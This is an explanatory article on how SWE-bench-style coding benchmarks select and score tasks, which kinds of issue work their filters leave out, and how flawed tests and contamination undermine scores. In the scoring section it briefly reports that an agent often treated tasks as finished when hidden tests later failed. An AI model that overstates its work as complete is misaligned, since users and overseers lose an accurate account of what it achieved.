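# Coverage gaps in SWE-bench-style issue-resolution benchmarks

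## How issue-resolution benchmarks are built and scored

Issue-resolution benchmarks measure how well AI coding agents repair and extend existing software. Their tasks come from public projects on GitHub, a website that hosts source code, where users file issues to report bugs, request features, or ask questions. The agent receives the text of one issue and a copy of the project's files, and must change the files to resolve the issue. Automated tests then check whether the changes work.

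*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The best model tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. Scores have risen a lot since then. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey that now covers papers up to May 2026, reports a score of 80.3% for agents built on Claude Fable 5. That score is on SWE-Bench Pro, a later and demanding benchmark in the same family.

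A benchmark score is an average over the tasks that the designers managed to collect, and the usual collection method favours bugs that somebody fixed by changing code and that a test can check. Software projects also receive many questions, feature requests, complaints about documentation, and reports of crashes caused by user error. Showing that a benchmark omits some of these is easier than showing that the omission changes a score or a ranking, and finding the direction of the change is harder still.

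### From a bug report to a test task

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. A user found that its `kernS` function, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The user filed an issue titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment", which means that the program tried to read the variable `kern` before it had a value, and included the few lines of code that triggered the crash. Someone then opened a pull request, a proposed set of file changes that a project's maintainers can review. It contained a fix and a new test asserting that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The maintainers merged the pull request, adding both the fix and the test to SymPy.

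OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this case as an example of a good task. To turn it into a task, the benchmark's builders use version control to restore the project's files to the state from which the pull request started, known as the base commit. They split the pull request by file path. Changes to files with a word like "test" in the path become the test patch, and the rest become the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. The issue's title and description become the problem statement. Jimenez and colleagues also include comments made before the pull request's first commit, but exclude later ones because they could give the answer away.

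Next, the builders run the tests twice, once with only the test patch applied and once with the gold patch added. A test that fails in the first run and passes in the second, such as the `kernS` assertion, is a fail-to-pass test. Tests that pass in both runs are pass-to-pass tests, which guard against repairs that break something else. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The builders discard any candidate with no fail-to-pass test, because automated scoring could not distinguish a solved version from an unsolved one.

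The agent receives the snapshot and the problem statement, but not the gold patch or the tests. An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools for reading and editing files and runs it in a loop. The scaffold can affect the score a great deal. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human annotators, rose from 23% to 33.2% when the model was moved from the SWE-Agent scaffold to Agentless. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a difference between two models run in different scaffolds may be partly due to the scaffolds.

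The evaluation program applies the agent's patch to the snapshot, runs the tests, and counts the task as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds. A patch that fixes the `kernS` crash but breaks one older test scores zero, the same as an empty patch. The resolution rate is the share of tasks resolved, and 76.4% of the papers that Jiang and colleagues surveyed report it.

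"Resolved" therefore means "passed these tests", which is close to "fixed the issue", but the tests can reject a reasonable fix or accept a faulty one. In one scikit-learn task, the issue points out that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether that is intended. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for that reason. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a patch for another SymPy issue passes the benchmark's tests although it no longer raises an exception that the gold patch correctly keeps. The agent also cannot check its patch against the hidden tests. Anthropic, describing its own SWE-bench agent in January 2025, noted that the model often treated a task as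 finished when the hidden tests later failed.

### Finding the place to change

Before anyone can repair `kernS`, they have to use the issue and the project to identify the files, classes or functions that must change. This is called issue localization. The `kernS` report comes close to stating the answer, but many reports don't. *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a security hole in a website's user-profile page that has to be fixed in a shared validation routine the report never mentions. In a real case, also from SymPy, a user noticed that version 1.7 had changed the internals of `Symbol` objects and blamed "some parent class" without saying which. When *Kimi-Dev* (2025) compared several trained versions of one model on this issue, most of the attempts edited the file that defines `Symbol`. That was a plausible guess, but the difficulty was working out which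 parent class the user meant.

The early SWE-bench results give some idea of how hard it is to find the code that needs changing. An average SWE-bench project has about 3,000 non-test files, and the gold patch edits 1.7 of them on average. Jimenez and colleagues first used a keyword search to choose files for the model, but in almost half the tasks it missed every file that the gold patch edited. When they gave Claude 2 the right files instead, its resolution rate rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. It reached 5.9% when they also collapsed all the code except the parts around the edited lines. Finding the right code was clearly an obstacle, but far from the only one, since Claude 2, a 2023 model, still failed about 94% of the time when it was shown where the edits belonged.

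The usual measure of localization is Acc@5. The agent returns a ranked list of locations for each issue, and *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the issue as a success if *all* the relevant locations are among the first five. Acc@5 is the share of issues that succeed, and it can be computed separately for files, classes and functions.

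Acc@5 counts an issue as a success only if the agent's top five files include all the files the reference fix edits. If the fix edits two files and the agent ranks one first and the other sixth, the issue counts as a failure, just as if the agent had found neither. If the fix edits six files, the agent can't succeed, because only five places count. Wrong guesses are not penalized, so a one-file fix succeeds even with the right file in fifth place behind four irrelevant ones. Acc@5 will therefore tend to be lower on a benchmark whose fixes edit more files, even if agents search no worse there.

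Localization scores and resolution rates also rest on different evidence. The resolution rate depends on how the patched code behaves, so an agent may solve the issue in a way no human thought of. Localization scores compare the locations the agent lists with those changed by the known fix, so a sound repair elsewhere counts as a miss. Jiang and colleagues point out that a correct location doesn't guarantee a correct patch either. But localization doesn't need a test, which is a large practical advantage for anyone who wants to cover a wider range of issues. A benchmark can include an issue that was resolved by correcting a line in a manual or giving advice in a comment, provided somebody can say which line had to change.

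### Four ways to sort an issue

Zhang and colleagues used that freedom when building MULocBench, a localization benchmark. To describe the issues they collected, they classify each one along four dimensions.

| Sorting | What it describes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Issue type | What the reporter raises | Execution failure, unexpected result, enhancement request, usage question |
| Root cause | Why the issue arose | Implementation bug, design deficiency, user-induced problem |
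| Location scope | Whose file must change | In-project, third-party, runtime, user-authored |
| File category | The function of the changed file | Code, test, configuration, documentation, asset |

A runtime file is a file that a program creates or needs when it runs but that isn't stored with the project. An asset is supporting material such as an image, a data file or a block of prompt text.

An issue's type can be a usage question, where nothing is broken, such as how to use SponsorBlock, a tool for skipping sponsored segments in videos, from a Python script. Its root cause can be user-induced. For example, the image generator Fooocus quit on some users without loading its model until they corrected their own configuration settings. Its location scope can be a user-authored file. In an issue from Ansible, a tool for administering computers in bulk, a user got an error from a loop in their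 own file, and changing `sysctl.values` to `sysctl['values']`, as another user suggested, fixed it. Ansible's maintainers can't merge a fix into that file. The file category can be a configuration file, as in an issue that was resolved by changing the version number of the library numpy in `requirements.txt`.

The `kernS` issue, classified the same way, is an execution failure caused by an implementation bug, and the fix changed code and test files inside the project. An error reported to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, was also a crash caused by a bug, but the bug was in a separate project named InterHand2.6M, so the location scope is third-party. A benchmark can cover many categories in one of these dimensions but few in another.

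Each issue has one type and one root cause, so the shares of issue types add up to 100%, as do the shares of root causes. The shares of file categories add up to more than 100% because a single fix may well touch code, tests and documentation together.

### Coverage gaps and the task mix

A coverage gap is a kind of work that exists in practice but is absent from a benchmark or has too little weight in it. For example, Zhang and colleagues counted no usage questions in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that puts SWE-bench Verified at 87% bug fixes, 9% feature requests and 4% refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Whether 9% is too little for feature requests depends on whose work the benchmark is supposed to represent. It may be about right for a team that maintains an old library, but it is almost certainly too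 low for a team building a new product.

The effect of weighting on a score is simple arithmetic, so long as each task belongs to exactly one category:

overall score = sum over categories of (share of category) × (success rate in category)

The task mix is the share of each type of task in a benchmark, and it can affect agents' overall scores. In an invented example, Agent A resolves 80% of bug reports and 20% of feature requests, while Agent B resolves 60% of bug reports and 50% of feature requests. These rates are the same in both rows below.

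| Task mix | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% bugs, 10% features | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74% | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59% |
| 40% bugs, 60% features | 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44% | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54% |

Agent A scores 15 points higher on the bug-heavy mix and 10 points lower on the other. The agents tie when bugs make up 60% of the tasks. Someone who used the top row to choose an agent mainly for building features would pick the wrong one.

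The ranking reverses only because each agent leads in one category. If agent A had led in both, it would have stayed ahead on any mix applied to both agents, though the size of its lead would still have changed. Scores are more sensitive to the mix than rankings are. With two categories, changing the mix shifts an agent's score by the change in one category's share times the gap between the agent's two success rates. That is 0.5 × 60, or 30 points, for A and 0.5 × 10, or 5 points, for B. An agent that resolved 55% of the issues in each category would score 55% on any mix. A skewed mix therefore distorts an average only where success rates differ between categories, so showing a distortion requires success rates as well as category counts.

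OpenAI applied this reasoning to SWE-bench, with difficulty as the category. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which has a larger share of easy tasks. If the easier mix fully explained the increase, success rates within each difficulty band would have stayed the same. OpenAI saw roughly that pattern between SWE-bench and SWE-bench Lite. On Verified, rates also rose within the bands, which fits OpenAI's account that the screening had removed impossible tasks at every difficulty level. This shows a weakness in the formula, because a "success rate on bug reports" applies only to the bug reports that were selected, and different filtering can change it even when the task mix stays the same.

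When a benchmark's only problem is the wrong category weights, readers who have the success rate for each category can often correct the overall score by recomputing it with their own weights. This correction is less reliable when a category has few tasks. Four per cent of 500 tasks is 20 tasks, so each one changes the refactoring success rate by 5 percentage points, and an observed rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

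If a benchmark omits a category, a team can't recompute an agent's score for its own mix of work. Suppose a benchmark contains only bug reports, and agent A scores 80%. For a team whose work is 60% bugs and 40% feature requests, the bugs contribute 48 points and the feature requests could add anywhere from 0 to 40, so the agent's true score is between 48% and 88%. The 80% benchmark score may be too high or too low for that team, and only a test on feature requests can show which.

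## SWE-bench, Lite and Verified: what the selection rules remove

Jimenez and colleagues produced SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks by filtering 93,139 pull requests from 12 projects, which they chose from the 100 most downloaded packages on PyPI, Python's public package index. They wanted heavily used projects because these tend to have good documentation, clear rules for contributors and plenty of tests. They published counts at three points in the process, so a dash in the table marks a rule that has no count of its own.

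| Rule | Candidates left | Work that the rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| A pull request in a popular Python project | 93,139 | Issues settled by an answer in a comment; other languages; small and private projects |
| The maintainers merged it | – | Rejected and abandoned fixes |
| It names an issue in the same project that it resolves | – | Fixes in another project; repairs that nobody had reported |
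| It edits a test file | 11,407 | Documentation-only and configuration-only fixes; code fixes that came without tests |
| The project installs and its tests run | – | Issues about broken installations; versions that the builders could not set up |
| No test relies on a name that the fix introduces | – | Many new features |
| At least one test goes from fail to pass | 2,294 | Refactoring; changes that no test detects |

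The first row excludes any issue that never led to a pull request, because the pipeline starts from pull requests and works back to issues. For example, the Ansible user who needed `sysctl['values']` got the answer in a comment, and no pull request followed. The PyTorch crash caused by InterHand2.6M fails the third rule because the fix and the issue belong to different projects. That rule also removes some ordinary repairs, because a script looks for phrases like "fixes #24" in the pull request's title, description and commit messages, and developers sometimes forget to write one.

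The test-file rule removes pull requests that don't touch a test file. Configuration and documentation changes, such as changing the numpy version in `requirements.txt` or correcting a manual, can therefore appear in SWE-bench only alongside a change to the tests.

Next, the builders set up an environment by hand for each release of each project and threw out any candidate whose code would not install or whose tests would not run. This tends to remove issues that report a broken installation, because the builders had to install the broken version first.

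For fairness, Jimenez and colleagues used the naming rule to drop candidates whose tests, before the fix, stopped with the errors Python raises for a missing name. If a pull request adds a function and its test calls the function by name, an agent that writes an equally good function under another name will fail, and the issue usually doesn't mention the name. The rule affects new features most because they often arrive as new functions. Some features remain in SWE-bench. Of the 2,289 tags on its issues, 167 mark features and 442 mark bugs, but most mark neither, and the true shares are in dispute.

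The first four rules leave 12% of the pull requests, and the last three leave 20% of those. Jimenez and colleagues say that failed installations and test runs generally remove about half of the candidates. That would leave about 5,700, so the naming and fail-to-pass rules must remove about 3,400 more. The best evidence on the earlier rules comes from a much larger collection, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which started with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 projects. Requiring tests made the first big cut. Keeping only pull requests with both tests and a linked issue then shrank the pool nearly tenfold.

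These rules skew the sample because a pull request's chance of passing them depends on the kind of work it involves. A low survival rate alone isn't evidence of skew, since a random 2% of all pull requests would represent them quite well.

### Two further rounds of filtering

SWE-bench Lite exists to make testing cheaper. The SWE-bench website gives its filters in full. The builders removed a task if any of these held:

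- the issue had fewer than 40 words, or contained an image, an external link, or a reference to a specific commit or to another issue or pull request
- the gold patch edited more than one file, had more than three hunks (separate blocks of changed lines), or created or deleted a file
- the tests checked the wording of an error message

Lite is a sample of 300 of the remaining tasks. The one-file limit greatly affects coverage because it excludes, for example, a fix in which a developer repaired a function and updated its manual page in a separate file. The ban on images mainly affects Matplotlib, a plotting library. About a third of its SWE-bench tasks include an image in the issue, compared with roughly 2% of tasks overall.

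According to the website, the 300 tasks preserve the difficulty spectrum of the full benchmark. The ratings that OpenAI later collected don't bear this out: developers put about 22% of SWE-bench's tasks at more than an hour, but fewer than 10% of Lite's. The scores point the same way. All six models that Jimenez and colleagues ran on both sets did better on Lite. Claude 3 Opus went from 3.79% to 4.33%, Claude 2 from 1.97% to 3.00%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 1.31% to 2.67%. The order of the models stayed the same, except that Lite separated two that had tied. So here the filters raised the scores and left the ranking alone, as far as anyone can tell from such weak models. (Claude 2's 3% is nine tasks.)

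Verified addresses a different concern, that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for issues too vague to act on and for fail-to-pass tests that would reject a valid fix. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for each fault, and OpenAI used the most severe rating, so a single 2 or 3 removed the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as vague and 61.1% for their tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all.

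Given those percentages, at least 31% of the tasks must have had both faults, or about four in five of the vague ones. This overlap makes sense because a test written for one repair will tend to reject the other repairs that a vague issue allows.

OpenAI admits that the screening was probably too strict. It certainly removed vague issues, which developers deal with all the time. Brand and Denain point out in their June 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI that a developer with more context could have solved some of them. In a real project, the developer would ask the reporter what they meant.

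The screening also removed long tasks at a much higher rate than short ones. Tasks over an hour made up 22% of the 1,699 screened, but only 45 of them, about one in eight, came through, compared with more than one in three of the shorter tasks. This was despite OpenAI including as many of the surviving long tasks as it could before filling the remaining places at random. Long tasks were probably removed more often because their fixes involve more decisions that an issue can leave unspecified but a test can check.

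### Small fixes in a few projects

According to Brand and Denain, annotators rated 39% of the tasks that remained in Verified as taking an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, 52% as taking 15 minutes to an hour, and about 8% as taking one to four hours. They rated three of the 500 tasks as taking more than four hours. The gold patches get longer as the estimated time increases, changing an average of 5 lines in the first group, 14 in the second and 50 in the third.

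The estimated times may be too short. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to settle much, and the engineers may not have known the projects. Still, the "39% under 15 minutes" figure is an estimate, and it is better evidence of how the tasks rank by size than of how long they take.

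Brand and Denain attribute the small size of the tasks to both the screening and the original pipeline, which favours small, isolated bugs by requiring a merged pull request with changed tests. They also found that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier and that nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django. Five projects supply over 80% of the tasks. Simon Willison counts 231 from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx, 34 from Matplotlib, 32 from scikit-learn and only one from Flask.

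Django didn't start out so dominant. It and Matplotlib contributed almost the same number of pull requests, and then the rules separated them.

| Stage | Django | Matplotlib |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 16,914 (18%) | 16,545 (18%) |
| After the merge, issue and test-file rules | 2,880 (25%) | 1,057 (9%) |
| SWE-bench | 850 (37%) | 184 (8%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 231 (46%) | 34 (7%) |

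Django's share of the tasks grew at every stage of selection. This may have as much to do with its developers' habits, such as linking issues and writing tests, as with the nature of their work. A Verified score mostly measures performance on Django and SymPy rather than on Python programming in general.

The skew towards Django hardly changes the score of one early model, Claude 2, raising it by about half a percentage point. Jimenez and colleagues report Claude 2's results by project for runs in which they gave it the right files. It resolved 6.2% of the Django tasks, 3.1% of the Matplotlib tasks and 1.9% of the SymPy tasks. If each project is weighted by the number of pull requests collected from it, Claude 2 scores about 4.5%. With Verified's proportions, it scores about 5.1%. This calculation corrects only for the mix of projects, and doesn't show how scores would change if the tasks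 from each project covered more kinds of work.

### Which exclusions automatic scoring needs

Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark this way because they wanted problems that were hard for models but had solutions a computer could check. Earlier coding benchmarks mostly set self-contained puzzles that could be solved in a few lines. SWE-bench's problems came from real users, and the projects' own developers had already written the solutions and tests. Two laboratories that run the same patch through the same tests should get the same result, without anyone making a subjective judgment about the code. Because the process needs little human labour, anyone can repeat it to collect new tasks. Jimenez and colleagues concede that passing tests doesn't guarantee good code, since model-written code is often less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's.

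Scoring by tests requires two of the rules: the software has to run, and at least one test has to go from failing to passing. Most refactoring can't meet the fail-to-pass rule.

The test-file rule is less clear-cut, because the person who writes the test needn't be the person who wrote the fix. Benchmark builders could write tests for code fixes that came without any, and for many configuration fixes too, though this would take labour and make the check less independent. Jimenez and colleagues dropped the rule when they collected 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests to train a model, since they didn't need to score those. Unit tests can't check whether a corrected sentence in a manual is right, so the designers' choice to score by unit tests excludes documentation. A localization benchmark can include it and still score automatically.

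The number of tasks the installation rule removes depends mostly on how much effort goes into making them run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports runs that leave out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on the group's machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, but Anthropic later repaired the remaining tasks and ran all 500. These omissions have little effect on Verified scores. Epoch estimates that leaving out its 16 tasks changes a score by at most 3.2 percentage points and expects a much smaller effect, since models in earlier runs had solved 11 of them. The loss could matter much more in the original pipeline, where about half the candidates failed at this stage.

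The linked-issue rule supplies a useful problem statement in a user's own words, but scoring doesn't require it. Requiring a merge is an easy way to get a reference solution that someone responsible has approved. SWE-bench uses only popular Python projects for convenience, and Jimenez and colleagues hoped to extend the method to other languages. Lite's limits on files and hunks save money and make the tasks easier to handle, but scoring would work without them.

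Verified's screening is easier to justify, because if the tests accept only one reading of a vague issue, the score partly measures luck. Removing such issues is one remedy, but rewriting them or letting the agent ask a question would have kept more of the awkward cases.

A benchmark that scores only by tests has to exclude issues answered in comments, because there is no patch to run. Including them requires another way to judge answers, with some loss of objectivity.

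### Verified in 2026

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. Contamination means that a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for things the issue didn't specify. One task, from the code checker pylint, has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. The naming rule should have excluded this task. Another task comes from a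 SymPy pull request that fixed three issues, but the agent sees only one of them while the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to Verified as a whole, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. Still, it comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't pick. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10%.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, and Gemini did so given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter named `edit_only` around version 4.1, which the hidden tests required.

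Both problems come from the selection rules. The rules favor famous public projects, which a model will have seen in training, and they require tests that developers wrote to accompany one fix, not to judge other people's fixes.

Scores have still kept rising. OpenAI reported that the best result had reached 80.9% by February. On 1 September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that runs the models in a common scaffold, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, a difference of four tasks between first and third place.

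These numbers are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. A score of 97% leaves 15 failures, so even if all of them were among the 82 faulty tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 67 tasks of a kind that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human. Perhaps the auditors were too pessimistic about what a good engineer can guess, or perhaps the model remembered the answers. The score alone doesn't show which, and that is essentially OpenAI's complaint.

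Vals AI now lists the benchmark as archived, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, still has a section on it. OpenAI moved to SWE-bench Pro, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken as well. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which would include the hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. An audit trail would help with faulty tasks, but kinds of work that were never in the benchmark would need a separate record.

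### Newer collections

Several teams have automated the pipeline since 2025, largely to get more and newer tasks. They kept most of the original selection rules.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) presents SWE-bench-Live, which reuses SWE-bench's collection script. It takes only issues created after January 2024, so that models are less likely to have seen them, and it draws on a far wider set of projects, with 3,316 Python projects meeting its criteria for popularity and activity. Each task still needs an issue, a pull request and a change to the tests. *SWE-rebench* (2025) started from about 450,000 pull requests with linked issues. It too requires new or changed tests, and it rejects any pull request linked to more than one issue. That rule excludes some larger pieces of work, but it would also have excluded the SymPy task with the two invisible issues.

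*SWE-Bench++* (2025) uses only merged pull requests that explicitly resolve an issue and edit test files, from projects with more than 10,000 lines of code. *daVinci-Env* (2026) covers only Python and excludes pull requests that lack a linked issue with a written description.

*SWE-rebench V2* departs furthest from SWE-bench. It covers 20 languages, with Python making up 21.6% of the tasks and Go 20.6%. It also relaxes the linked-issue rule. Where no issue exists, it generates a problem statement from the pull request's description and patch, which lets in fixes for problems that nobody had reported. These statements are somewhat less realistic because they are written with knowledge of the fix, which a user filing a bug report doesn't have. Every task still needs tests, so the benchmark leaves out documentation corrections that came without them and questions that maintainers answered in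 comments.

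## MULocBench: counting what two earlier benchmarks leave out

Zhang and colleagues published MULocBench in September 2025. They built it starting from issues, whereas SWE-bench was built by working back from pull requests. They also used MULocBench's categories to compare it with SWE-bench Lite and with LocBench, another localization benchmark.

MULocBench started with 10,000 issues, 200 drawn at random from each of the 50 Python projects with the most stars on GitHub (users star a project to bookmark it or show approval). It includes only closed issues with evidence that somebody had resolved them, and only if that evidence made clear which files mattered. That left 1,100 issues from 46 projects.

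For 716 of these, the evidence is a merged pull request. For another 63, it is a commit with no linked pull request. A script extracted the changed locations from these patches. The other 321 issues have only a comment confirming that a suggestion worked, so the researchers worked out the location by hand. For example, a user of the face-swapping program Deep-Live-Cam mentioned having changed a `VideoCapture(camera_index)` line in `ui.py`. The researchers traced this to line 203 of `modules/ui.py`, in the function `render_video_preview`.

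### How the researchers labelled the issues

Zhang and colleagues derived their categories from the issues themselves, using a method called card sorting. They drew a random sample large enough for a 5-point margin of error at 95% confidence, which for 1,100 issues means about 285. Two of the researchers independently described each sampled issue in a few words, settled their disagreements, and grouped similar descriptions into categories. They then independently labelled the remaining issues with those categories and needed no new ones.

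To measure how well the two labellers agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scores were above 0.7 in the first round and above 0.75 in the second. With three root causes of roughly equal size, two people labelling at random would agree about a third of the time, so a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to agreement on about 83% of issues. The labellers then discussed the issues they disagreed on. This level of agreement is respectable for this kind of work, but a difference of a few percentage points between two benchmarks could easily come from the labelling.

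Zhang and colleagues take most of their category examples from four issues: the PyTorch crash that led to the InterHand2.6M project, the Fooocus failure, the SponsorBlock question, and one concerning gpt-engineer, a program that has a language model write software.

| Dimension | Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue type | Execution failure | The software won't install, start or keep running | PyTorch code stops with an error that `torch.cuda` has no attribute `comm` |
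| | Unexpected result | The software runs but does the wrong thing | Fooocus exits without loading its model or showing an error |
| | Enhancement request | Someone wants a new feature or an improvement | A developer wants gpt-engineer to drop unnecessary configurations such as `tdd` |
| | Usage question | Someone asks how to do a task, find a file or understand the code | How to use SponsorBlock from a Python script |
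| Root cause | Implementation bug | The code contains an error | A call to `torch.cuda.comm.broadcast`, which doesn't exist |
| | Design deficiency | Something is missing or badly arranged | The unnecessary gpt-engineer configurations |
| | User-induced problem | The user misused or misunderstood the software | The wrong settings in Fooocus |
| Location scope | In-project | The file is stored with the project | Three files in gpt-engineer |
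| | Third-party | The file belongs to another project | `common/nets/module.py` in InterHand2.6M |
| | Runtime | The program creates or needs the file when it runs | `config.txt` in Fooocus |
| | User-authored | The user wrote the file | The Ansible user's loop |
| File category | Code | Source code | `common/nets/module.py` again |
| | Test | Code that checks other code | `tests/test_collect.py` in gpt-engineer |
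| | Configuration | Settings for building or running the software, or a list of the libraries it needs | `presets/default.json` in Fooocus |
| | Documentation | Text that explains the project | `README.md`, for the SponsorBlock question |
| | Asset | Other supporting material | `gpt_engineer/preprompts/spec`, a block of prompt text |

Some of these boundaries are debatable. Zhang and colleagues define an implementation bug as an error in the project's own implementation, and the project here is PyTorch, where the user filed the issue. But the faulty line is in InterHand2.6M, which called a function that PyTorch doesn't have. PyTorch's maintainers could reasonably call that misuse of their library, which would make it a user-induced problem. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can't reveal a questionable label that both annotators chose.

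### The three benchmarks as shares

Chen and colleagues built LocBench to correct SWE-bench's bias towards bug reports. They collected bug reports filed after October 2024 and searched GitHub for phrases such as "latency improvement" and "buffer overflow" to find performance and security issues, which they had GPT-4o classify. They left out fixes that changed more than five Python files or more than ten functions. LocBench contains 560 issues: 242 bug reports (43%), 150 feature requests (27%), 139 performance issues (25%) and 29 security issues (5%). These shares partly reflect what the researchers searched for, so they don't show how often users file each kind of issue.

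Zhang and colleagues excluded 10 LocBench issues that were duplicates or linked to the wrong pull request, and counted the other 550. They published their comparison as raw counts, and the table adds the shares.

| Category | SWE-bench Lite (300) | LocBench (550) | MULocBench (1,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue type** | | | |
| Execution failure | 123 (41%) | 130 (24%) | 439 (40%) |
| Unexpected result | 137 (46%) | 211 (38%) | 261 (24%) |
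| Enhancement request | 40 (13%) | 209 (38%) | 276 (25%) |
| Usage question | 0 | 0 | 124 (11%) |
| **Root cause** | | | |
| Implementation bug | 232 (77%) | 240 (44%) | 380 (35%) |
| Design deficiency | 68 (23%) | 310 (56%) | 399 (36%) |
| User-induced problem | 0 | 0 | 321 (29%) |
| **Location scope** | | | |
| In-project | 300 (100%) | 550 (100%) | 1,035 (94%) |
| Third-party | 0 | 0 | 23 (2%) |
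| Runtime | 0 | 0 | 24 (2%) |
| User-authored | 0 | 0 | 33 (3%) |
| **File category** | | | |
| Code | 300 (100%) | 550 (100%) | 889 (81%) |
| Test | 300 (100%) | 263 (48%) | 258 (23%) |
| Documentation | 95 (32%) | 56 (10%) | 259 (24%) |
| Configuration | 0 | 23 (4%) | 167 (15%) |
| Asset | 3 (1%) | 0 | 48 (4%) |

Raw counts are misleading here because MULocBench is almost four times the size of Lite. Execution failures make up 40% of MULocBench's issues (439) and 41% of Lite's (123). If MULocBench's mix is the standard, only LocBench has too few execution failures. The counts for test files are fairly close across the three benchmarks, but a test file appears in every Lite issue and in fewer than a quarter of MULocBench's.

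The matching shares of execution failures may still cover different problems. The category includes failed installations, which SWE-bench's installation rule tends to remove. Lite's 41% is therefore probably mostly crashes in working installations, like the `kernS` error.

The gap is clearer for enhancement requests, which make up 13% of Lite and 25% of MULocBench. MULocBench's share rises to 28% if its usage questions are excluded so that both benchmarks cover the same three issue types. On that basis, unexpected results make up 46% of Lite but only 27% of MULocBench. LocBench overrepresents enhancement requests, at 38%.

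Lite has no issues in six of the categories. Five of these gaps follow largely from the requirement that each issue have a merged pull request in the project where the user filed it. The sixth category is configuration files, which a pull request can change. Lite has no issues there because each of its gold patches edits a single file, and that file is always code.

MULocBench also gives an idea of how much SWE-bench's test-file rule removes. Only 258 of its 1,100 issues involve a test file, so at most 23% could pass that rule. Even among the 779 issues with a pull request or commit, at least two-thirds have no test change. SWE-bench would therefore leave out most of this ordinary maintenance work, not just issues that come from user questions or mistakes.

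Most issues in Lite are bugs, but the exact share depends somewhat on whether issues are classified by what the user reported or by the cause. Chen and colleagues classified the 300 issues as 254 bug reports, 43 feature requests and 3 security issues, so bugs make up 85% by report. Zhang and colleagues counted a similar number of enhancement requests, 40, but attributed 68 issues to design deficiencies. At least 28 of those 68 were therefore reported as crashes or wrong results, since a user may report as a bug something that the developers never designed the software to do. Classified by cause, 77% of the issues are bugs.

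### Ninety-five documentation files that should not be there

Lite appears to cover documentation better (32%) than MULocBench does (24%), which is odd for a benchmark that scores by unit tests. The 32% figure is also hard to reconcile with the one-file limit that the SWE-bench website gives for Lite. If all 300 gold patches edit code, none can also edit a separate documentation file.

Zhang and colleagues must have looked beyond the gold patches, since they count a test file for all 300 issues. The test patches could contain some documentation, because SWE-bench's builders sorted files by path, and the tests for Sphinx, a documentation generator, process sample pages. But that seems unlikely to account for 95 issues in a set drawn mainly from other projects. Zhang and colleagues may instead have counted files in the original pull requests that the released gold patches omit. Both explanations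 are guesses, so the 32% is best left out of any claim about what Lite covers.

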